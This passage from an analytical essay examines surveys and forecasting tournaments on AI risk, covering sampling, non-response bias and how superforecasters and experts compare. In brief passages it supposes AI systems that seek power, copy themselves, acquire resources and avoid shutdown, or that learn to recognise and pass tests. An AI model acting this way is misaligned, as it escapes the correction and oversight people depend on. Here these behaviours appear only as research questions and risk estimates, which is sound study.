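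Their unfamiliarity may also have come partly from professional habit. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, traces the habit to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising. Afterwards, researchers preferred rigorous results to predictions about the future. This was a sensible response to a long run of failed predictions, but it gave them little reason to study a literature about systems that didn't exist yet. The essay adds that so many capabilities now exist that discussing them takes much less speculation, which makes the habit a weaker reason for not engaging with alignment.

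Machine learning researchers make a similar complaint about people who worry about AI. In ESPAI, 55% said people's concerns about future risks from AI were "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research. They may have meant the general public rather than alignment researchers. But each side can easily dismiss the other for not knowing its subject, and neither complaint is much evidence of how hard alignment is.

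The ESPAI question based on Russell's argument partly avoids this issue, because respondents read a description of the problem before judging it and needed no special vocabulary. A short description cannot replace knowledge of the research, and the answers compare alignment only with other problems in AI. But the 57% who called alignment harder were judging its difficulty directly, so their answer is better evidence about that difficulty than the estimated 5% chance of extinction, which also depends on deployment, correction and the wording of the question.

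## Who is invited to expert surveys and who answers

ESPAI's results describe the researchers who received an invitation and accepted it. Survey organisers draw their invitations from a list called the sampling frame, and the people they invite decide whether to reply. If those who reply differ in opinion from those who don't, the results have non-response bias. Payments and reminders can reduce that bias, but they can't correct for the omission of people from the sampling frame.

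### Who is on the list

For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They emailed the 92% whose addresses they found. The main strength of this selection rule is that it gave the organisers no chance to favour individuals who agreed with them.

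The survey's organizers did choose the venues, though. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the list leaves out FAccT and AIES, which Mitchell considers the top venues for AI and ethics. It also leaves out anyone who had not recently published at the six venues, probably including many company staff whose work is secret and many alignment researchers who post their work online. The 2022 survey had covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and authors from the four added venues held similar opinions. Adding more machine learning conferences would therefore probably change the results little, but this tells us less about the effect of adding ethics conferences.

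O'Donovan and colleagues drew their broader list from 43,325 papers under four AI headings on the online archive arXiv. They identified 165,226 authors and invited a random sample of 99,516. An engineer who once co-wrote a paper applying AI to bridges could be on this list, and 32 respondents said their job did not involve AI at all. The survey was available only in English.

The Forecasting Research Institute chose experts by prominence for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025 and surveys the same people repeatedly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, say they wanted the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. They also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most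 influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others. At least one of the first three surveys was completed by 339 experts, 119 of them in policy.

Policymakers tend to consult people they have heard of, so any selection in who gets public attention carries over to this list. Murphy and colleagues also give the four groups equal weight, so economists count as much as computer scientists. That is reasonable for forecasts of employment or electricity use, but harder to defend for a question about alignment difficulty. LEAP has no separate group for alignment researchers and mostly counts them as industry or policy people, so their views can't be identified from the published comparison of the four groups.

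MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* drew on 272 experts chosen for their knowledge of risk. They included risk and governance staff from banks and other large companies, specialists from the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics, and government policymakers. This suited the study's purpose of comparing 24 kinds of AI risk, but people who consider AI risk overblown rarely take jobs working on it. The panel is therefore a better guide to how the risks rank than to how large any of them is.

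*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer in several rounds, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can revise their own. This clears up misunderstandings but makes agreement in the final round weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who answered separately. Many panellists were rewarded with co-authorship, which probably appeals most to people building a career in the subject. The panel put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for each of 18 risks if AI companies and governments carry on as they are. The study counts a financial loss of over $100 billion as a catastrophe, so these figures are less alarming than they look beside ESPAI's 5%.

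### Why one survey has two response rates

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts every survey started. AI Impacts gives the same survey's rate as 4%, counting only the responses that O'Donovan's team analysed. The table shows both surveys as percentages of all invitations sent.

| Stage | ESPAI, 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 20,066 | 99,516 |
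| Surveys opened or started | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Surveys completed | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Responses in the analysis | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

O'Donovan and colleagues used only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked "yes" on a consent form, which excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. The usual figure for ESPAI's response rate, 15%, is slightly inflated because it leaves out 1,607 email addresses that didn't work. On the same basis, ESPAI's rate was still about three times as high as theirs. Payment probably explains part of the difference, since ESPAI offered $50 and O'Donovan and colleagues offered nothing.

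LEAP's response rate was also low. Of the 4,013 people on its expanded lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. The rate was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry.

Grace and colleagues note that large surveys usually get low response rates. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but its expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. ESPAI therefore did fairly well for its size. This is a fair defence of the organisers' work, but it doesn't reduce any bias caused by nonresponse.

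### How far non-response could move the result

In ESPAI, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of very advanced AI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. The response rate was 15%, so these people make up 0.38 × 0.15 = 5.7% of everyone the invitation reached. Based on the answers alone, the true share in that whole group could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the other 85% agree with them, to about 91% (5.7% + 85%), if all of them do.

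The true share is very unlikely to be near either limit, but the lower limit is still useful. About 1,000 researchers with papers at leading venues gave at least a 10% chance, regardless of what everyone else thinks. This refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which is one of the main reasons AI Impacts gives for surveying researchers.

For a more realistic range, suppose that worried people are k times as likely to answer as everyone else. If s is their share of respondents, their share of everyone invited is

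p = s/(s + k(1 − s))

With s at 38%, this gives:

| Worried people's chance of answering, compared with others | Their share of everyone invited |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 55% |
| Equal | 38% |
| 1.5 times as high | 29% |
| Twice as high | 23% |
| Three times as high | 17% |

The response rate, which isn't in the formula, limits how large the bias can be, but within those limits the bias depends on k. So a survey that 15% of people answer can be almost unbiased, while one that half of them answer can be quite misleading.

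The 5% median is more sensitive to response bias than the 38% figure. About 58% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If they were only 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest, they would be a minority of those invited, and the true median would be below 5%. For the true median to be zero, the respondents who gave the outcome some probability, at least 64% of the total, would have to be about 1.8 times as likely to answer as those who gave it none.

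LEAP provides a rare measurement of something close to k. Murphy and colleagues found that 14% of the people they invited had ties to effective altruism, compared with 28% of those who responded. People with such ties were about 2.4 times as likely as others to enter the sample, though some may have come through recommendations. The definition of a tie was deliberately broad and included anyone whose work focused on AI safety or whose employer had received funding linked to the movement.

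Even so, a small group has a limited effect on the total. If 80% of people with these ties, and 30% of everyone else, would give at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the share who would do so is 37% among everyone invited and 44% in the sample. This seven-point error is smaller than the one in the table for a k of 1.5, because there the difference in willingness to answer applies across the whole population.

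Murphy and colleagues corrected their sample by "raking", a standard polling method. It gives underrepresented groups more weight and overrepresented groups less, until the sample matches the original list on traits such as age, experience and ties to effective altruism. The results hardly changed. But these were forecasts about AI's progress and use, such as its electricity consumption, and people with ties to effective altruism may differ from others much more on catastrophe than on those questions.

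Staff of leading AI laboratories were 18% of those invited to LEAP but only 8% of those who responded. Raking can correct for this only by assuming that the few who answered think like the many who did not. ESPAI had a similar gap. Grace and colleagues compared public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. All three surveys therefore have relatively few responses from people at AI companies, a few of whom have seen much stronger evidence than anyone else.

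### Grace's case that the bias is small

Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people worried about AI have probably not inflated the survey's results by much. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and people who don't know that a survey covers extinction can't easily decide to answer for that reason.

However, the email also contained the organisers' names and links to earlier, well-publicised surveys. In 2022 Grace tried different logos and affiliations, including MIRI's, and found no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment. Equal response rates wouldn't rule out a selection effect anyway, because a MIRI logo could attract some worried people and put off as many sceptics. The vague wording also didn't work on everyone. A few people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety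 had received their invitations, and Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part.

Payment may reduce selection by opinion, because it gives people a reason to answer that has nothing to do with their views on AI. In a pilot, people offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate than people offered nothing, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. But $50 for about 16 minutes of work means more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer, so payment may also increase selection by career stage.

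Mitchell, who ignored the invitation, suspected that the survey would attract junior people with less email to answer. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as authors in general. This seems to have had little effect on the result, since 59% of the highly cited respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same as among all respondents. The figure was 48% for respondents with 20 or more years in their field.

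Grace also points out that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so very few can have quit over the questions about extinction. This is convincing for people who started answering, but it doesn't cover the 492 people (15% of those who opened the survey) who answered nothing. Some may have been like Thomas Dietterich, the critic of ESPAI's questions, who told Scientific American that he read them and then declined.

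In the worst case, all 492 would have given less than 5%. Then, if the people who opened the survey were otherwise typical of those invited, only 49% of researchers would give 5% or more, and the median would be just below 5%. This assumption is very pessimistic, because people who answered nothing could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Most of them probably left because they were busy.

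People who refuse on principle could also affect the results. In 2024 Grace asked non-respondents why they had declined. Only 12 answered, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as more attention to long-term risks. Grace thinks it possible but unlikely that opinion explains about 10% of non-response. Even if it did, and all of those people would have given less than a 10% chance, the 38% would fall only to 35%, assuming the remaining non-respondents resemble the respondents. Grace is therefore right that the effect would be small.

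A small group of activists is also very unlikely to have produced the 5% median. Even if all of the 10% of respondents with a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had given at least 5%, 53% of the other respondents would still have given 5% or more.

Grace separately checks respondents who had thought about these impacts "a little" or "very little". Their median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to answer a survey because they feel strongly about it, so this is good evidence that commitment to the cause does not explain the result.

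But the check doesn't remove non-response bias, because the people in this subset still chose to answer. A researcher who feels vaguely uneasy about AI may be slightly more willing to open an email about its future than one who finds the topic silly, even if neither has thought about it much. A mild tendency like this could move the median. The check also excludes convinced sceptics who have thought hard about the risk, along with the convinced worriers.

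Its larger weakness is that the people least likely to have answered because of their opinions also have the least basis for those opinions. Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave a median of 9%, but worried people may simply think about it more. (One of Grace and colleagues' tables suggests a much wider gap, with 71% of the more thoughtful group giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Another gives what appears to be the same group a median of 5% for the same outcome, so the two tables can't both be right.)

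The other team's 2019 survey provides a partial outside check on ESPAI. Grace and colleagues report that it went to 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors, of whom 524 (20%) took part. The survey's median was 2%, compared with 5% in ESPAI. A modest bias in ESPAI would produce a gap in this direction, but so could other differences between the surveys.

A more direct test would be to pay some people much more than $50, as Grace suggests. If many more of them answered and their estimates were about the same, the bias would probably be small. If the estimates fell as the response rate rose, the drop would suggest roughly how much the original survey had overstated researchers' concern.

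### Critics who would not be satisfied by a higher response rate

Some critics object to the questions, regardless of who answers them. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in ESPAI and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyse the risk carefully and would rather see money spent on research into each risk.

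Others suspect the funders, because Coefficient Giving, which supports much of the alignment field, helped to pay for ESPAI and LEAP. Grace replies that much of the money raised for ESPAI goes to respondents, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias while trying to create it. That is a reasonable answer to a charge of manipulation, but a weaker one to the suspicion that organisers and funders who already share an interest in extinction will naturally ask about it.

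O'Donovan and colleagues go further and object to treating AI researchers as forecasters at all. If they are right, non-response hardly matters for ESPAI's forecasts, because a 100% response rate would only record researchers' guesses more accurately.

This is a strong objection to quoting 5% as a measurement of the risk. Grace largely agrees, and says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. But she argues that every AI policy rests on a guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

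O'Donovan and colleagues avoid forecasts in their own approach, but they acknowledge that it is still subject to self-selection. So few of the invited authors replied that the share of all of them who would name existential risk as their top worry could in principle be anywhere from about 0.1% to 96%. AI Impacts adds that O'Donovan and colleagues don't appear to report any attempt to measure or reduce non-response bias. Researchers who care about AI's effects on society may have been especially willing to answer a survey about them, which could have raised the share of answers about misuse and misinformation.

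The objection to forecasting largely doesn't apply to the ESPAI question about alignment difficulty, which asks how hard the problem is compared with other problems in AI, not what will happen. But non-response bias could still affect the result. Of those who responded, 57% called alignment harder. If people with that view were 1.5 times as likely to respond as the other researchers invited, they would make up 47% of everyone invited.

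## What superforecasters are selected for and how they have done on AI

Superforecasters earn the title by forecasting subjects other than AI, so their opinions about alignment can't directly affect whether they qualify. They are therefore a useful comparison for groups that people join partly because of such opinions. But success in forecasting tournaments also depends on habits of thought, such as expecting things to stay much as they are, and those habits may affect estimates of AI risk.

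### How someone becomes a superforecaster

The label "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events within the following year. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, whose methods Kokotajlo (2019) reviews in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The project's leaders, including the psychologist Philip Tetlock, picked out the most accurate volunteers and had them work together. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts superforecasters at 1.5% of an already unusual group, since its members had volunteered out of interest.

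Tournament organisers usually score a forecast by its squared error:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Doing well over many questions takes calibration, which means that about 70% of the events a forecaster puts at 70% happen. It also takes some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. When researchers combined many people's forecasts, superforecasters had an error of 0.146 and other forecasters had an error of 0.195.

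Combining forecasts is a large part of the method. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, describes superforecasting as a team process that gets its signal from aggregating forecasts. The track record is therefore better evidence for trusting the median of a group of superforecasters than for trusting the opinion of any one of them.

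Superforecasters' record is mostly on questions with usable base rates. A forecaster estimating whether a government will fall within six months can count how often similar governments have done so, then adjust for the news. No such count exists for AI systems more capable than people. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find. This concession is significant because Tetlock did more than anyone to establish superforecasting.

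The record also contains little about very small probabilities. Ezra Karger, who led the XPT, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer is between 20% and 80%. It would take a lot of evidence to tell whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate. Suppose one person gives 0.38% for each of 100 unrelated disasters, another gives 3%, and none of the disasters happens. That outcome had a probability of 68% on the first person's figures and 5% on the second's. It therefore favours the first by about 14 to 1, but nobody has a record like this for events that could end civilisation.

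The way a question is asked can also distort estimates of small probabilities. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the organisers asked for odds, with examples of rare events, instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, expected superforecasters to be less affected because they are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the organisers had not tested it.

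Selection by accuracy may also favour people who expect little to change. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance to every dramatic change that a tournament asks about, and another gives 15%. If 5% of the changes happen during the tournament, their average squared errors are 0.048 and 0.058, so the first is more likely to become a superforecaster. If the world then speeds up and 15% of such changes happen, the second does better, at 0.128 against 0.138, but the first has already been selected. People disagree about whether AI will bring much faster change, and a good forecasting record from a slower period cannot settle that question.

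### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT was the first large attempt to get superforecasters and specialists to forecast existential risks together. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, biological, nuclear and other risks. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes its four stages:

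1. Participants answered alone.
2. They discussed their forecasts in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise them.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision.
4. Participants saw the forecasts and arguments of other groups and could revise a last time.

The tournament had 59 questions, many covering several dates, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on it. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. They couldn't wait for the outcomes at later dates, so for those they rewarded participants for predicting how other participants would answer. They also offered bonuses for persuasive explanations.

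At the end of the tournament, superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave a median 3% chance. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion.

The question counted an outcome as extinction only if AI killed everyone or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Many participants argued that this would be extraordinarily difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to seek them out. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, superforecasters gave 2.13% by 2100. The experts' figure was about four times as high, half the ratio for extinction. Some of the disagreement behind the 0.38% extinction figure was therefore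 about how hard it is to kill almost everyone, which has nothing to do with alignment.

The experts were also a selected group. Most worked on these risks at universities, research laboratories or think tanks. The organisers also advertised on a web forum for effective altruists, inviting people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and offering $2,000 to $10,000 for taking part. Two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, with a third to settle disagreements. According to the tournament's report, which the institute published with *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup.

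Suppose the 42% figure also holds for the AI experts. If those who had been to a meetup were no more worried than the rest, removing them would leave the median at 3%. If instead all of them gave estimates above 3%, everyone below the median would belong to the other 58%. About 86% of that group (50/58) would then have given estimates below 3%, and the group's median could be far below 3%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because going to a meetup is more a sign of curiosity than of agreement.

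About half of the experts (51%) dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the results suggested that joining such a tournament was odd for a specialist but normal for a superforecaster, so the experts who stayed might be unusually open to strange ideas. Nobody has tested this, though a personality questionnaire would be an inexpensive way to do so.

The tournament rewarded participants for predicting other people's answers. Those who did this better, among both experts and superforecasters, gave lower estimates of extinction risk, which seems to favour the sceptics. But superforecasters did well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and talk to each other a lot, and knowing one's colleagues well is weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. Superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting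 experts' answers.

### Superforecasters on alignment difficulty

Superforecasters estimated how hard alignment is in a smaller project than the XPT, which did not include that question. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the argument for AI catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability. Open Philanthropy later paid $231,000 for superforecasters to review it. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) compares their figures with Carlsmith's.

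The premises concern AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand their situation. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, and all of them cover the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
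| Alignment difficulty: systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
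| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought alignment was more likely to be hard than Carlsmith did, although he was much more worried overall. Multiplying the first three figures gives a 42% chance that people will be able and eager to build such systems and that aligned ones will be much harder to build. Carlsmith's figures give 21%. The disagreement is all in the last three premises, which multiply to 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters. (The superforecasters' six medians multiply to only 0.2%. A group's medians need not multiply to its median for the whole argument, and that was 1%.)

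This is the best available evidence that superforecasters who gave catastrophe a low probability still expected alignment to be hard, but thought the world would mostly cope with it.

In Carlsmith's third premise, though, "difficulty" means only that one kind of system is harder to build than another, not that developers will fail to build the harder kind. A superforecaster who gave the premise 90% might still have expected developers to succeed, at greater expense, before deploying anything dangerous, and so given a low probability to high-impact failures. The 25% for high-impact failures therefore probably reflects some optimism about alignment as well as about testing, regulation and caution, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

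Carlsmith thinks the last premise, that losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe, is largely a matter of philosophy, on which he has little reason to defer to forecasters. This hardly affects the comparison, because if the superforecasters had given that premise 95%, as he did, their six figures would still have multiplied to only 0.5%.

Individual answers varied widely around the group's medians. In September 2022, before any discussion, 20 superforecasters separately answered the question about alignment difficulty. Their answers ranged from 5% to 100%, with a median of 50%. The median had risen to 58% by May 2023, possibly because of their later discussions, other superforecasters joining, or the release of ChatGPT in between. Disagreement this wide about one premise shows that people can have excellent forecasting records without sharing a method for assessing it.

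Carlsmith moved his estimate a little toward the superforecasters' overall figure. He gave three reasons for not moving further: their written arguments had not persuaded him, their record was less proven on long-run questions, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. The last reason is reasonable only if he had roughly anticipated how much lower their figure would be, and by his own account he had not explicitly forecast it.

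### Technical depth and the discount on expert opinion

People who distrust the superforecasters' low figures say most of the forecasters did not know enough about AI. One superforecaster who took part in the XPT recalled that many others suspected recent progress was the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that it was hard to get them to look closely. Another participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post, disputed that most superforecasters had engaged with the arguments in any depth, and said their own subgroup barely argued at all. A sceptical participant, in turn, found that most of the worried camp had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning.

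Defenders reply that superforecasters rarely know as much as specialists, and do well by collecting specialists' opinions and deciding how far to trust them. In the XPT they could read the surveys of AI researchers. If they gave a lower figure, it may be because they concluded that people who study a danger for a living tend to have feared it already. The risk of extinction also depends on how governments, armies and companies would react, which superforecasters may know more about than AI researchers do.

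A discount for selection is justified in principle, but going from 3% to 0.38% is a large one, about 2.1 in log-odds. In the main example of the threshold model, selection raised the entrants' average by 1.7. For selection to explain the whole gap in the XPT, it would have to be stronger than in that example, or opinions in the wider population would have to be more spread out. The experts' years of study would also have to deserve no weight. Doubts about whether AI could reach every remote village may explain some of the rest of the gap. The full discount would be hard to justify as a correction for bias alone.

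The Carlsmith review gives a rough idea of how technical knowledge affects superforecasters' opinions, because Good Judgment recruited some with AI expertise and some without. In the first round, ten from each group answered the question about alignment difficulty, and the median was 65% among those with AI expertise and 40% among the others. But on high-impact failures, the AI experts' median was lower, at about 14% compared with 40% for the rest. Both groups' medians for the whole argument were well below 1%.

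Each group had ten people and their answers varied widely, so these differences could easily be due to chance. If they are real, critics are partly right that superforecasters without technical knowledge underestimate the difficulty of alignment. But the critics are wrong to expect that more knowledge would have led to a high estimate of catastrophe, because the superforecasters who had it were just as confident that things would turn out all right.

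Not all good forecasters give low estimates. Sempere, who estimated about 10%, belongs to a group with a very strong forecasting record. Readers who want to follow "the best forecasters" on AI risk can therefore get quite different answers depending on whom they include.

### How the AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

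| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The same advance in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to a single result that favours the experts by a factor of two to four. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. A factor of two to four is meaningful evidence, but it doesn't justify dismissing superforecasters as a source on AI.

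Contests on AI benchmarks that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 suggest a similar pattern, though accounts of them conflict. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin, while Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. In the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says instead that experts underpredicted progress even more than forecasters did. In both accounts, nearly everyone's predictions were too low, and a large surprise in the first year did not prevent another.

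Across all 38 XPT questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts did worse than superforecasters where they expected too much of a technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they expected technology in general to advance quickly, as language models did.

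Simple rules, such as predicting no change or extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters of either kind. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. People who expect little to happen score well in a tournament over such a period. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the combined forecasts were still no more accurate than extending the trend.

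The finding most relevant to the debate about catastrophe is that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Sceptics therefore can't argue that the low estimates come from the better forecasters, but the finding doesn't support the high estimates either.

A separate survey gives similar evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts for AI benchmarks were mostly good. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best system scored 40.7%. People who expected machines able to do every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them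 later. They were all forecasting only a year ahead, so their success is not comparable with the failures in the XPT, but it does show that people can be very worried about AI and still forecast its short-run progress well.

### How superforecasters have changed their minds

Superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI, as good forecasters should after such a miss. The best evidence comes from LEAP, whose organisers asked participants in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026 to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so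 the gap roughly halved in nine months.

On some questions superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. LEAP defines AGI as affordable AI that beats most top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the median dates were 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a median date of 2028 among superforecasters for AI to beat them on a forecasting benchmark, compared with 2030 among experts.

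In the Carlsmith review, in May 2023, superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070. The later forecast gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it does arrive this century, even odds that it arrives by 2047. Together these imply a 40% chance by 2047, 23 years earlier than in the review. The comparison is rough because the people and definitions differed, but a shift of two decades in three years suggests that the earlier forecasts had a weak basis.

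Superforecasters now agree with experts about how capable AI will become, and their higher expectations have not obviously made them more pessimistic. In the 2026 survey, 69.8% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. We can't infer their current estimate of extinction risk from this, since someone can expect a good outcome and still fear a small chance of a terrible one.

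### Why accuracy about capabilities may not carry over

Superforecasters' errors about AI benchmarks are some reason to doubt their forecasts of catastrophe, because a forecaster who expects powerful AI too late will also overestimate the time available for aligning it.

In a questionnaire after the XPT, 78 superforecasters and 23 experts gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI-caused extinction when the same people had not assumed AGI. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is imperfect because the question that assumed AGI did not say that AI had to be the cause of extinction. Scepticism about AGI therefore accounted for a good part of the superforecasters' low figure, but assuming AGI narrowed the gap between the groups only from ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement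 would have remained even if the superforecasters had accepted the experts' view of AI capabilities.

Forecasting a benchmark is also very different from judging alignment difficulty. Forecasters can extend the trend in a benchmark's published scores and check their predictions on a known date. Alignment has no agreed measure of progress, so they don't get the feedback they need to become calibrated. For example, a model's good behaviour in tests could mean that its developers have aligned it or that it has learned to recognise the tests, and the two explanations have opposite implications for more capable systems.

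Skill at forecasting benchmarks does not reliably carry over even to other facts about AI. The people in Epoch AI's survey who predicted FrontierMath closely expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real share. Revenue and public opinion are much easier to measure than alignment, and the forecasts covered only a single year.

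Forecasters on both sides seem to share this view of short-run evidence. After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for a longer debate on AI. The concerned group put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The organisers looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would move the groups' estimates closer. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the best of these questions would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

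One of these questions, fairly close to alignment, was whether independent evaluators such as METR would conclude that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put the chance of this happening by 2030 at about 1%. If it did happen, they said, their estimate of the chance of extinction would rise tenfold, to 1%, which is still far below the other group's.

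## Whether studying alignment changes people's estimates

Months of debate in the forecasting projects barely changed either side's views, but most participants had formed those views beforehand. A newcomer who spends a year studying alignment may be easier to persuade. If studying alignment makes people more worried, the high estimates of alignment researchers partly reflect something they have learned. But if most of them were worried before they began, their estimates reflect who chose the subject more than what they learned from it.

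### Why knowledge and worry might go together

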